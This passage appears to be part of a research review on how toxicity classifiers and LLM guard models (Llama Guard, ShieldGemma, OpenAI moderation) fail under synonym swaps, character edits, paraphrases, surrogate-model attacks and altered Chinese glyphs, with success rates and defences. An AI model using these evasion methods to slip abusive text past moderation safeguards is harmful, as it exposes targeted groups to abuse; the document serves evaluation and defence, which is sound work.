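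The recommended version of ToxicTrap combines synonyms with small character changes. For each word, it considers the 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding, which places words with similar uses close together. It also inserts, deletes or swaps letters, or replaces one with a lookalike symbol. A substitute must be the same part of speech, and the sentence must stay similar according to an encoder. The constraints also limit changes to 10% of the words, but successful edits to tweets changed about 19% on average, so that limit cannot have applied strictly to them.

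The table shows the attack success rate for four search methods, with the average number of queries in brackets. A genetic search keeps a population of edited texts and recombines them.

| Search method | Comments, one verdict | Comments, several labels | Tweets, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by gradient | 98.7% (27) | 97.7% (30) | 67.6% (50) |
| Greedy, words ranked by hiding them | 99.3% (48) | 98.8% (49) | 72.2% (48) |
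| Genetic | 92.7% (846) | 88.9% (877) | 80.5% (1,026) |
| Beam | 99.7% (659) | 99.5% (756) | 90.1% (442) |

The search fooled both comment classifiers almost every time, and having to defeat several labels at once hardly slowed it. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier gave "The village idiot" a toxicity score of 93%, but the score fell below 1% after the program replaced "idiot" with a coarser insult. Both words were spelled correctly, so the model seems to have learned to react to one insult but not the other, which is an example of the shortcut problem.

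The tweet classifier was harder to flip, perhaps because of its training data. About 5% of the training comments were toxic, compared with about 83% of the training tweets. When a familiar insult disappears, a model trained mostly on harmless text may default to "benign", while one trained mostly on abuse may default to "offensive".

These rates cover only texts that the classifier caught before any editing. The single-verdict comment classifier missed 40% of the unedited toxic comments in the test set, and the searches don't measure those misses.

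Bespalov and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on the edited texts (adversarial training). The greedy search's success rate fell from 72% to 11% on tweets. On comments, it fell only from 99% to 60% against the classifier that gives a single verdict, and from 99% to 72% against the one that assigns several labels. The attacks on comments that still succeeded needed about twice as many queries. Retraining barely changed performance on unedited text, and the single-verdict classifier's F1 score stayed at 0.823.

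In a further test on tweets, they trained the classifier on edits from five other search methods and then attacked it with ToxicTrap. Only 6% of the attacks succeeded, which suggests that the protection extends to new attacks. However, ToxicTrap was not entirely new to the model, because the five methods also used character changes and synonyms, in some cases drawn from the same embedding. The training also lowered the classifier's F1 score on ordinary tweets from 0.73 to 0.685.

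### How far the success rate depends on the search

An attack's success rate depends on both the classifier and the search method. Against the same tweet classifier, the greedy search succeeded 72% of the time with an average of 48 queries, while the beam search succeeded 90% of the time with 442. The genetic search used more than twice as many queries as the beam search but succeeded less often, so more queries don't guarantee a higher success rate. On the two comment classifiers, the greedy search succeeded so often that more queries could barely raise the success rate.

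The list of permitted edits matters even more. When Bespalov and colleagues switched off character changes and allowed only five synonyms per word, the greedy search succeeded on 34% of tweets. The rate rose to 67% with 20 synonyms and 70% with 50. Two testers could report very different rates for the same classifier because one used a longer list. Longer lists also contain worse synonyms, so some of the extra successes may come from edits that changed the tweet's meaning.

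A more direct way to compare classifiers is to count the single-word changes that would flip their labels. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful edits in earlier work changed only one word. When they ran the search method CLARE on a BERT model that judged film reviews, 66% of its successful edits changed a single word. Some words also worked repeatedly, such as "online", which led a news classifier to file multiple business articles under technology when inserted.

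They define the flip capability κ of a word w as the share of correctly classified sentences whose verdict changes when w replaces some other word in the sentence:

κ(w) = (sentences that w can flip) / (all correctly classified sentences)

If a word can flip 30 out of 200 sentences by replacing a word in each, its κ is 0.15. A classifier's robustness, ρ, is 1 minus the average κ over its whole vocabulary, so a classifier that no single word could flip would have a ρ of 1.

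Calculating κ exactly would take billions of queries, since the vocabulary had about 30,000 words and the datasets about 10,000 sentences of 30 words each. Xu and colleagues instead use gradients to estimate which replacements are most likely to cause a flip, test those first and stop after a fixed number of failures in a row. This search budget affects the measure too, since stopping early will miss some flips. The estimate of κ is therefore a lower bound and the estimate of ρ an upper bound.

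About 95% of the words had a κ of at least 6.5%, so almost any word could flip some sentences. A search that changed one word per sentence, using only the 50 words with the highest κ, succeeded on 93.5% of film reviews. TextFooler, a well-known greedy search that can change several words, succeeded on 72.4%. Finding those 50 words requires white-box access, but anyone who has the list can use it without such access. The list is a systematic version of the dictionary of altered words that Hosseini and colleagues imagined in 2017.

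For toxicity, κ would be more useful if it counted only replacements that shouldn't change whether a comment is toxic. It counts every flip, including those that change the meaning. Replacing a comment's only insult with "table" should make the score fall, so a good classifier would give "table" a high κ on such comments. Testers could, for example, put different identity terms into harmless sentences and count how many sentences each term pushes over the threshold.

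### Checking the edits: TaeBench

The same objection applies to automated searches in general. In one ToxicTrap test, a language model supplied the substitute words and replaced a slur with "child". The classifier correctly rated the result non-toxic, but the program recorded a successful attack.

For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 search recipes, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap, against three classifiers and collected 936,742 edited texts. Some were plainly invalid. For example, a complaint that "incompetent idiots" were running Seattle had become one about "capable geeks". The team filtered the texts in four steps to remove such cases, and had people check 200 texts from each stage.

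| Filter | Texts left | Texts removed | Share of remaining texts that people judged toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | – | 88.5% |
| Exact duplicates | 475,248 | 461,494 | 88.8% |
| Poor grammar | 425,048 | 50,200 | 88.7% |
| Unnatural wording | 401,782 | 23,266 | 88.0% |
| Not toxic, according to two models | 264,672 | 137,110 | 94.2% |

The filters removed 72% of the texts, but more than two-thirds of those were duplicates, because similar recipes often found the same edit. The human check gives a better estimate of how many edits were invalid. In that check, about 11% of the raw texts were no longer toxic, and about 20% did not read naturally. The 11% figure depends on how toxicity is defined. The annotators' instructions counted a non-explicit request for advice about sex as toxic, but Jigsaw's definition of a rude or disrespectful comment would not obviously cover such a request.

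The last filter was also too strict. It kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic, and one of them was right only 76% of the time. Based on the human percentages, about 353,000 toxic texts went into this step and about 249,000 came out. By that estimate, roughly three-quarters of the texts it removed were still toxic. Both models could detect the toxicity in the texts that remained, so those texts may be easier for other classifiers too.

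Zhu and colleagues sent the filtered texts to four systems not used in the search: Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, the guard model Llama Guard, and the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, run with GPT-3.5. The highest reported success rate was 77%, against Llama Guard. But the team counted every edited text that a system missed, even if the system would also have missed the original. These rates therefore need to be compared with the miss rates on unaltered toxic texts.

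| System | Unaltered comments missed | Edited comments missed | Unaltered tweets missed | Edited tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |

Llama Guard already missed 44% of the unaltered comments, so the edits account for at most part of the 77% "success rate" against it. OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer edited comments than unaltered ones, so the 22% "success rate" against it is no evidence that the edits flipped any results. NeMo Guardrails missed only 9% of edited comments and 7% of edited tweets, but Zhu and colleagues give no figures for the unaltered texts.

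The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the edited texts came only from toxic originals that the first three classifiers had caught, and a single original could produce many edited texts. The caught originals were probably easier than average, so the true effect of the edits may be larger than the differences in the table. To measure it properly, a tester would take only the originals that a system catches and count how many it misses after editing. All four systems were versions from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI has since replaced the model tested here.

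The team also ran the searches in the opposite direction, editing harmless texts until a classifier flagged them. This produced 102,667 edited texts, of which only 4,193 passed the filters. The last filter removed the largest share, rejecting about 90% of the remaining texts because the models did not judge them harmless. The searches often seem to get a harmless comment flagged by making it toxic. Among the surviving texts based on Jigsaw comments, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 3% and NeMo Guardrails 60%. The difference between the two systems' miss rates therefore partly reflects how readily each one flags text.

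Retraining on the edited texts had a similar side effect. A DistilBERT classifier that had missed 75% of the edited toxic comments missed only 15% after training on the filtered set, but the share of edited harmless comments it wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 75%. Adding enough edited harmless comments to the training data lowered that share to 53%, with a miss rate of 16%. Filtering out invalid examples matters less for training than for measurement. Training on an equally large unfiltered sample lowered the miss rate almost as much, to 17%.

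### HateBench and its replication

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested searches on services in commercial use. They took 120 hateful texts written by language models that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open classifier called TweetHate had all caught, and tried five existing methods on them. DeepWordBug changes characters, PWWS and TextFooler replace words, TextBugger does both, and the fifth method uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text. All five methods had black-box access and could read the scores.

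TextFooler was the most successful, fooling each of the three detectors on about 97% of the texts. Three of the researchers checked a sample of edits for each method and detector, counting an edit as valid if the text was still hateful and still aimed at the same group. Multiplying the success rate by the share of valid edits gives a rough estimate of how often a method produced a real failure. The results for Perspective are below.

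| Method | Success rate | Edits still equally hateful | Estimated rate of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78% | 76% | 59% |
| TextBugger | 85% | 85% | 72% |
| PWWS | 93% | 71% | 67% |
| TextFooler | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| TextFooler, identity words protected | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| Paraphrase | 82% | 35% | 29% |

The estimates are approximate because each share of valid edits comes from at most 30 texts. Paraphrasing looked nearly as effective as the other methods, but it mostly worked by removing the hate or changing its target. The word-based searches often produced invalid edits by replacing the name of the group under attack. When Shen and colleagues stopped TextFooler from changing those names, its success rate fell but the estimated rate of real failures rose. The same happened with the other two detectors, where the estimated rates of real failures for the restricted search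 were about 92% and 95%.

These methods also needed between 82 and 504 queries per text on average, except for paraphrasing, which took fewer than 20. A person posting on a forum might be blocked long before making that many attempts, and usually wouldn't see the scores needed to rank the words.

To get round this, Shen and colleagues trained local copies of the detectors on the detectors' own outputs, searched for edits on the copies and sent only the final text to the real detector. The method resembles one that Gil and colleagues used in 2019, except that the copies are trained on the target's outputs. Between 21% and 50% of the edits transferred, depending on the detector and the type of copy. This was far fewer than with direct access, but each text took only one query. The copies had an advantage because they were trained on the same collection of machine-written texts that supplied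 the 120 test cases.

In 2026, Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. With the original 120 texts and attack code, they got nearly the same results for Perspective and TweetHate. Most success rates differed by less than one percentage point, and the largest gap was 5 points, for paraphrases tested on TweetHate.

Becker and colleagues also found a flaw in how the original team chose the texts. For OpenAI's service, the team counted a text as hateful if it scored above 0.055, but during the attacks it treated any score below 0.37 as a pass. Six of the 120 texts therefore already passed before anyone edited them. When Becker and colleagues drew a new random sample of 120 texts with matching thresholds, success rates fell by about 6 points on average across Perspective and TweetHate.

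Chance is a likelier explanation for this fall than the mismatched thresholds, to which Becker and colleagues attribute much of it. Only the OpenAI threshold was wrong, yet in their tables average success fell by about 8 points for Perspective, 5 for TweetHate and only 2 for OpenAI's service. A different set of 120 texts can easily shift a rate by several points. The researchers found the fall statistically significant, but they treated twelve comparisons as separate evidence when all of them relied on the same two sets of texts.

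Becker and colleagues could not repeat the attack on the moderation model that Shen and colleagues had used, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they attacked a September 2024 version of its successor. They checked only ten edited texts per method and detector by hand. Excluding paraphrases, 70% to 100% were still as hateful as the originals. They also generated new texts with nine language models. Three of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5-nano, produced no hateful text, so the new test cases came from older models and one by Mistral. TextFooler still succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on these texts.

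The newer OpenAI model was somewhat harder to fool. On the original texts, the success rate of the restricted TextFooler search fell from 96% to 83%. The unrestricted search's success rate rose slightly, from 97% to 99%, but it often succeeded by replacing the name of the group, in which case the model may have been right to pass the text. Simple character changes still worked on 71% of the original texts and 67% of the new sample.

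## Experiments with matched sentences and paraphrases

To measure how often two people who word the same thought differently will get different verdicts, researchers choose pairs of sentences before running the classifier on them. The success rate of an automated search doesn't measure this, because the search keeps editing a text until the verdict changes or the queries run out. Its success rate is therefore close to a worst-case figure.

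Adversarial searches and tests with preselected rewordings can give very different figures for the same classifier. Suppose a comment has 200 reasonable rewordings, and 2 of them flip its score. A thorough search will find one of the two and count the comment as a successful attack. A researcher who picks a single rewording beforehand will see a flip only 1% of the time. The search figure is a better guide to what a determined user could achieve, while the single-rewording figure better reflects how inconsistently the classifier scores ordinary changes in wording.

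Fixed pairs also make systems easier to compare, because every system gets the same sentences. People can also check the pairs before any model scores them. But the results hold only for the kinds of edit the researchers thought of.

### Swapping one identity for another

Dixon and colleagues had already put different identity terms into the same template. Garg, Perot and colleagues developed a similar idea into a measure called counterfactual token fairness, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018). Let f(x) be the score of a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of versions in which another identity word replaces the original one. The classifier is fair in this sense, within a tolerance ε, if

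|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Suppose a classifier scores "I am a gay man" at 0.45 and "I am a straight man" at 0.15. The gap of 0.30 exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so the classifier fails the test. At a toxicity threshold of 0.5, both sentences pass, so a flip rate would miss this unequal treatment. Conversely, two versions that score 0.52 and 0.48 are within the tolerance, but only the first is flagged as toxic.

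Garg and colleagues studied three remedies. "Blindness" hides from the model which identity a text mentions. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of comments with the identity words swapped to the training data. Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the model during training when its logits for a comment and a swapped copy differ. The team also tested the remedies on identity words held out of training, since a model might learn to treat only the words used in training alike.

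Swapping identity words can change a comment's correct label, because a stereotype that insults one group may be meaningless when applied to another. Longer comments add another difficulty because they can contain several identity words. A comment with three such words, each with ten alternatives, has 11³ − 1 = 1,330 altered versions. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) addresses this difficulty, whereas earlier methods had mostly dealt with short texts or texts containing a single identity word.

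*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) varied the apparent speaker instead of the target. It added explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and asked four language models whether the texts were hateful. The share of verdicts that flipped depended on the kind of marker, the ethnicity and the size of the model. These flips are harder to classify as errors than flips caused by misspellings, because people also take the speaker into account. Members of a group may use a word in a friendly way that would be a slur from an outsider.

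### HateCheck and pairs that should get different labels

HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues released in 2021, is a set of 3,728 short, human-checked English test cases. Its 29 functional tests each cover one kind of expression, such as threats, profanity, altered spellings or quotations. Many cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

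Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, count 2,046 linked pairs in the suite. The two sentences have the same label in 1,446 pairs, as when one is a respelling of the other, and different labels in the remaining 600. The first group tests for what Tramèr and colleagues call sensitivity errors, and the second for invariance errors.

Negating a sentence is an obvious way to make a pair with different labels. The HateCheck sentence "Women are just so sickening" is hateful, but "Women are not sickening" would not be. Counter-speech is harder to classify because a post that quotes the hateful sentence to object to it contains all the same words. A model that relies on individual words will flag both the original sentence and the objection. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of four language models that Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases that quote hate speech to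 challenge it. In its explanations, it acknowledged the quotation but still treated the quoted words as a reason to flag the text.

It might seem stricter to give a model credit only when it gets both halves of a pair right. But if errors on the two halves are independent, the share of pairs it gets right is simply the product of its accuracy on each half:

P(both right) = a₁ × a₂

In a comparison using film reviews paired with versions that people had minimally edited to reverse their sentiment, DeepSeek Flash was right on 95.5% of one half and 92.0% of the other. If its errors on the two halves were independent, it would get both reviews right in 87.9% of pairs, the product of the two accuracies. It did so in 87.7%. On all the pairs Wang and Song examined, including HateCheck's, the observed figure was within 0.8 percentage points of the product. Researchers therefore learn more from pairs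 by looking at which edits change the verdict than by only counting how many pairs a model gets right.

### Identity swaps on language models in 2026

In 2021, HateCheck tests showed that fine-tuned BERT classifiers misclassified abuse aimed at women about twice as often as abuse aimed at other groups. Wang and Song tested four language models from Chinese developers for the same imbalance on 24 and 25 September 2026. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

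For each group g, they calculated an excess error rate:

Δ_g = average over templates of (error on g − average error on the other six groups)

If a model misses 10% of hateful templates about women and an average of 2% of the same templates about other groups, its excess error for women is 8 percentage points. The sentences differ only in the group they name, so the gap can't come from one group having harder sentences.

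| Model | Hateful templates whose verdict depends on the group | Excess misses for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 |

All four models scored well on the usual measure, balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts), with results between 95.3% and 96.6%. MiniMax had the lowest score but was the most consistent across groups. Balanced accuracy therefore did not show which model would change its verdict when the group changed.

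The models also had to give a short reason for each verdict. For 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for other groups, it described the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. For example, it described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but the version about trans people as hate speech. These reasons may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. Wang and Song also sorted them by searching for set phrases rather than by reading each one.

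Some of these verdicts are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to identity, so readers may well find the second sentence more hateful even though HateCheck gives both the same label. A toxicity classifier should still flag both, because its task is to detect abuse whether or not it targets a group. The difference in wording also doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" as well, which is plainly about women in general.

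Wang and Song also tried adding a clearer definition to the prompt, HateCheck's own, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's explanations cited the omission. A few words in the prompt can therefore change verdicts on the same text.

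*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* describes a similar pattern in two older and smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Overall performance stayed fairly stable across seven definitions of hate speech, but the models misclassified different texts under different definitions. They usually classified explicit hate correctly and struggled with texts that depend on context. Some errors persisted under every definition, which suggests a weakness in the models and not just disagreement over definitions.

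The matched design can also show that an apparent bias has another cause. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess was only 3.6 points. Of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs is still a problem for the people who use them, but it isn't evidence that replacing "women" with "Black people" makes a harmless sentence look hateful.

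### Paraphrases of chatbot replies

Identity swaps change a word or two, but Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded whole sentences to test whether guard models would score them alike. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each model scored a chatbot's reply to a user's prompt, with the prompt included in the input. A high score means "safe", the reverse of a toxicity score, and the threshold was 0.5.

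In the paper's opening example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both sentences are polite refusals, yet the second score is below the threshold for safe text. The model may have responded to the word "unsafe" rather than the sentence's meaning, though a similar refusal containing "harmful" was among the most stable sentences in a later test.

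That test used two sets of 15 to 18 human-written paraphrases, one for refusing a request and one for agreeing with the user. An average safety score over many prompts can hide failures on individual ones. With the larger Llama Guard, "I apologize, but I'm not in a position to respond to that inquiry" averaged 0.997, but after at least one prompt it scored 0.93 lower than the standard refusal. The guard model is instructed to judge only the reply, but the user's prompt evidently affects the score too.

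For the main experiment, the researchers used Qwen 1.5, a small language model, to write replies based on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for testing the detection of subtle hate speech. The same model then paraphrased the replies and discarded any paraphrase it classified as changing the meaning. The table shows the label flip rate, which is the share of replies with at least one paraphrase that crossed the threshold. "Confidently unsafe" means a safety score of at most 0.25, and "confidently safe" means at least 0.75.

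| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

In the first column, between a third and three-quarters of the replies that a model had confidently called unsafe had a paraphrase that it passed. These shares would be near zero if flips happened only because texts started close to the threshold, so disputed labels near the threshold cannot fully explain them. The models under-flagged these paraphrases even though nobody had searched for weaknesses.

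But the first column is probably based on very few replies. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the counts, although the percentages narrow them down. The smaller ShieldGemma's unrounded figure of 53.12% requires at least 32 replies (17 flips). The larger one's figure fits 7 flips in 18 replies, in which case the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 61%. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 replies. Nearly all the replies in the test must therefore have scored as safe, and probably fewer than 10% of all replies had a flip.

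Some of the flips may also be correct, because language models tend to soften what they rephrase. In one example from a test with unusual styles, a reply that people with learning disabilities should be secluded from society scored 0.26. A version that recommended separation for their own protection and society's benefit scored 0.87. The idea is still objectionable, but the second version adds a kinder motive. Another rewording was harsher than the original. A formal sentence about returning to "national jurisdictions" became a blunt demand that people go back to their own country, and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Many readers would also find the blunt version more hostile.

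The automatic check was too weak to rule this out. The researchers tested Qwen on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When Qwen accepted a pair as equivalent, it was right 64% of the time. The paper also cites a precision above 90%, but only for Qwen's most confident answers, which left out over 93% of the truly equivalent pairs. The check probably worked better on the paraphrases, since most of them should be equivalent to the original sentences, while only about a quarter of the rated pairs were equivalent. Still, human judgments of the paraphrases would have been better evidence.

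### Why the flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases

Because one flip is enough for a reply to count, testing more paraphrases can only raise the label flip rate. If each of n paraphrases has an independent chance p of flipping, then

label flip rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of flipping a text's toxicity score, the share of texts with at least one flip is 5% with one paraphrase per text, 23% with five, and 54% with fifteen. A rate of 50% can therefore occur even when most paraphrases of most texts don't flip the score. With fifteen paraphrases per text, a 4.5% chance per paraphrase is enough to produce that rate.

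Real paraphrases are not independent. If one rewording of a text flips its score, others are more likely to flip it too, so the rate usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, if every paraphrase of the same 5% of texts flipped the score and no other paraphrase did, the rate would stay at 5% no matter how many paraphrases a researcher tried.

The label flip rate counts a text if any of its paraphrases flips the label, so the number of paraphrases matters as much as the search budget does in an automated attack. To make results comparable, researchers could also report the share of individual paraphrases that flip, which is closer to the risk that a single writer faces.

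The formula doesn't explain why the rates were so much higher for unsafe replies than for safe ones, unless unsafe replies had far more paraphrases. One likely reason is selection. When nearly all replies in a test score as safe, some of the few that score as unsafe do so because of unlucky wording. Almost any rewording of those replies will move the score back towards "safe".

### Training guard models to agree with themselves

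Pinneri and Louizos also retrained the guard models to score paraphrases alike. The method needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, it picks a target score p̂ and adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance from the target:

L = (1/n) × (|p₁ − p̂| + |p₂ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|)

Choosing the target is difficult because a model that called every reply safe would be perfectly consistent but useless. Using the mean of the scores as the target pushed the models toward this behavior. It often produced the fewest flips, but accuracy fell, and some models no longer gave any reply a confidently unsafe score.

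Their alternative converts the scores to logits and checks whether they are skewed. It sets a lower target, such as the 25th percentile, if a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, and a higher one, such as the 75th, if a few score as much less safe. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is slightly below the median, such as the 40th percentile.

Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. The two high scores pull the mean up to 0.46. The scores are also skewed towards "safe" on the logit scale, so the method uses the 25th percentile, 0.25. Training then lowers the two high scores towards the other three instead of raising the three low ones.

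The paper reports that this reduced variability by about 58%, which matches the drop in the average label flip rate from 36.1% to 14.9% across the three confidence bands and six models. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate collection of chatbot replies with human safety labels, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five models and barely changed for the sixth. These gains suggest that the models did not become more consistent just by labeling everything safe. Both versions of ShieldGemma still labeled fewer than half of the replies correctly.

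The 58% figure overstates the benefit because it gives the small unsafe band the same weight as the much larger safe one. When the researchers divided the replies at the threshold instead, flips became less common among replies originally scored as unsafe, but in five of the six models they became more common among replies originally scored as safe. For the larger Llama Guard, the flip rate among safe replies rose from 0.5% to 1.6%.

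Training also changed which replies counted as unsafe. For the smaller Llama Guard, the flip rate on the unsafe side fell from 79.5% to 36.8%. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 31 flips in 39 replies before training and 32 in 87 afterwards. If those are the true counts, the rate fell because the model scored more replies as unsafe, while the number of flips hardly changed.

Unusual styles flipped verdicts far more often than ordinary paraphrases did. The researchers rewrote replies in the style of Shakespeare, a legal document, a melodrama or a pirate, none of which were used in the paraphrase training. Before that training, between 6% and 49% of confidently safe replies had a restyled version that a model rated unsafe, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training lowered the rate for restyled replies in three models and raised it in the other three. For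 replies originally rated confidently unsafe, training made flips less common in all six models.

### Calibration and consistency

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the verdicts in which it is 80% confident. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

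Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m, and n is the total. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every verdict but only 70% are right, its error is 0.20.

Retraining for consistency improved calibration in four of the six models, although the training did not target it. Calibration error fell by 35% for the smaller Llama Guard (from 0.283 to 0.185) and by 28% for the larger one (from 0.256 to 0.183). The paper's summary gives a reduction of up to 40%, which is more than its tables show. The two ShieldGemma models improved by about 12% and 8%. The two Granite Guardian models were much better calibrated before retraining and got worse, with the smaller one's error rising from 0.047 to 0.089. The training seems to help mainly when a model starts out overconfident.

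Pinneri and Louizos also argue that the link runs in the other direction, with better calibration leading to fewer flips. They tested temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T. With T = 5, the scores of the two refusals in their opening example would change from 0.98 and 0.41 to about 0.69 and 0.48. The model would be less confident, but it would still classify one refusal as safe and the other as unsafe. Dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign, so, as the researchers point out, temperature scaling cannot create or remove a flip at a threshold of 0.5.

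Temperature scaling changed no verdicts, but it moved replies from one band to another, which reduced the average label flip rate across the three bands from 36.1% to 21.1%, a fall of 41%. Part of the 58% reduction from retraining may have the same cause. Calculating flip rates separately for each side of the threshold avoids this problem under temperature scaling, but retraining can still move replies across the threshold, as it apparently did for the smaller Llama Guard.

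### Altered Chinese characters

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes fixed changes to the written form of Chinese texts but keeps the words, unlike paraphrasing. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that also exist as separate characters. One kind of edit, decomposition, writes those parts side by side. The other, cross-script substitution, replaces parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, such as Japanese.

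The researchers took 980 texts from existing collections and marked the words that mattered most for each label, such as an insult or the name of a group. They then altered characters in those words, in the rest of the text, or in both. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, labelled each version as hostile towards a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too dependent on context to decide. Most of the models also labelled the texts when they were shown as images.

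To check that the altered characters were still legible, two annotators tried to identify the originals of 572 of them without seeing any context, and succeeded 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the edits preserve the message, although the annotators read single characters, not whole sentences.

In 176,916 comparisons between an original and an altered text, the models kept 75.7% of the verdicts that had been correct on the original. They had labelled about half the originals correctly, so the verdicts that became wrong lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Other edits corrected wrong verdicts and raised accuracy by about 7 points, so the overall drop was only 5.0 points. Comparing only overall accuracy before and after the edits would therefore have hidden most of the instability.

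The edits also caused errors in both directions. The share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless texts that they flagged as harmful rose by 4.7.

The models kept 77.3% of their correct verdicts when only the important words were altered, and 81.6% when only the rest of the text was. Altering both left 68.3%. The important words mattered more, as expected, but the models still lost 18% of their correct verdicts when only the surrounding words changed and the insult was untouched. In these models, at least, the score seems to depend on more than a few toxic words.

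The comparison between text and images fits the earlier explanation that unusual spellings break up a model's tokens. In a smaller, balanced set of 157 texts, models that received text kept 76.2% of their correct verdicts after cross-script substitution and 83.6% after decomposition. When they received images, the order reversed, with 80.7% for cross-script substitution and 78.1% for decomposition. A lookalike symbol has a different code from the part it replaces but looks almost the same in an image. The image results cover only ten of the twelve models, so the two pairs of figures are not perfectly comparable.

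Models differed widely in how many of their correct verdicts they kept when the text was altered. On the smaller set, with decomposition applied to the whole text, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 98.1%, GPT-5.5 kept 83.0% and Intern-S1-Pro kept 51.9%. With cross-script substitution, Gemini kept 91.5%, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7% and GPT-5.4 mini kept 48.0%. Gemini's results show that a model can read altered text without failing as often as the others did. Warning the models about disguised characters raised the average share of correct verdicts kept in text by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

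Disputed labels limit what these results show about errors. Before the researchers settled their differences, two annotators agreed on the labels only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). If the original label is doubtful, so is the claim that a model went from a correct verdict to a wrong one. The results still show that the verdict changed while the message stayed the same.

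### When different systems score the same sentence

Matched sentences can also show how much two systems differ. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave more than 1.3 million template sentences to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, often followed by a call to action. The rest were positive or neutral.

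The average score on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Sentences about Christians averaged 0.970 on Mistral's service and 0.588 on Perspective.

The systems' scores have different meanings and thresholds, so these gaps don't show that their verdicts would differ. Perspective's score predicts how many readers would call a text toxic, while the researchers asked the language models to rate hate speech directly. From the verdicts, Fasching and Lelkes inferred a threshold of about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.63 for Mistral's. A text scoring 0.5 would therefore be a violation on OpenAI's service but not on Mistral's. A site that switches services can't expect the same comments to pass under its old threshold.

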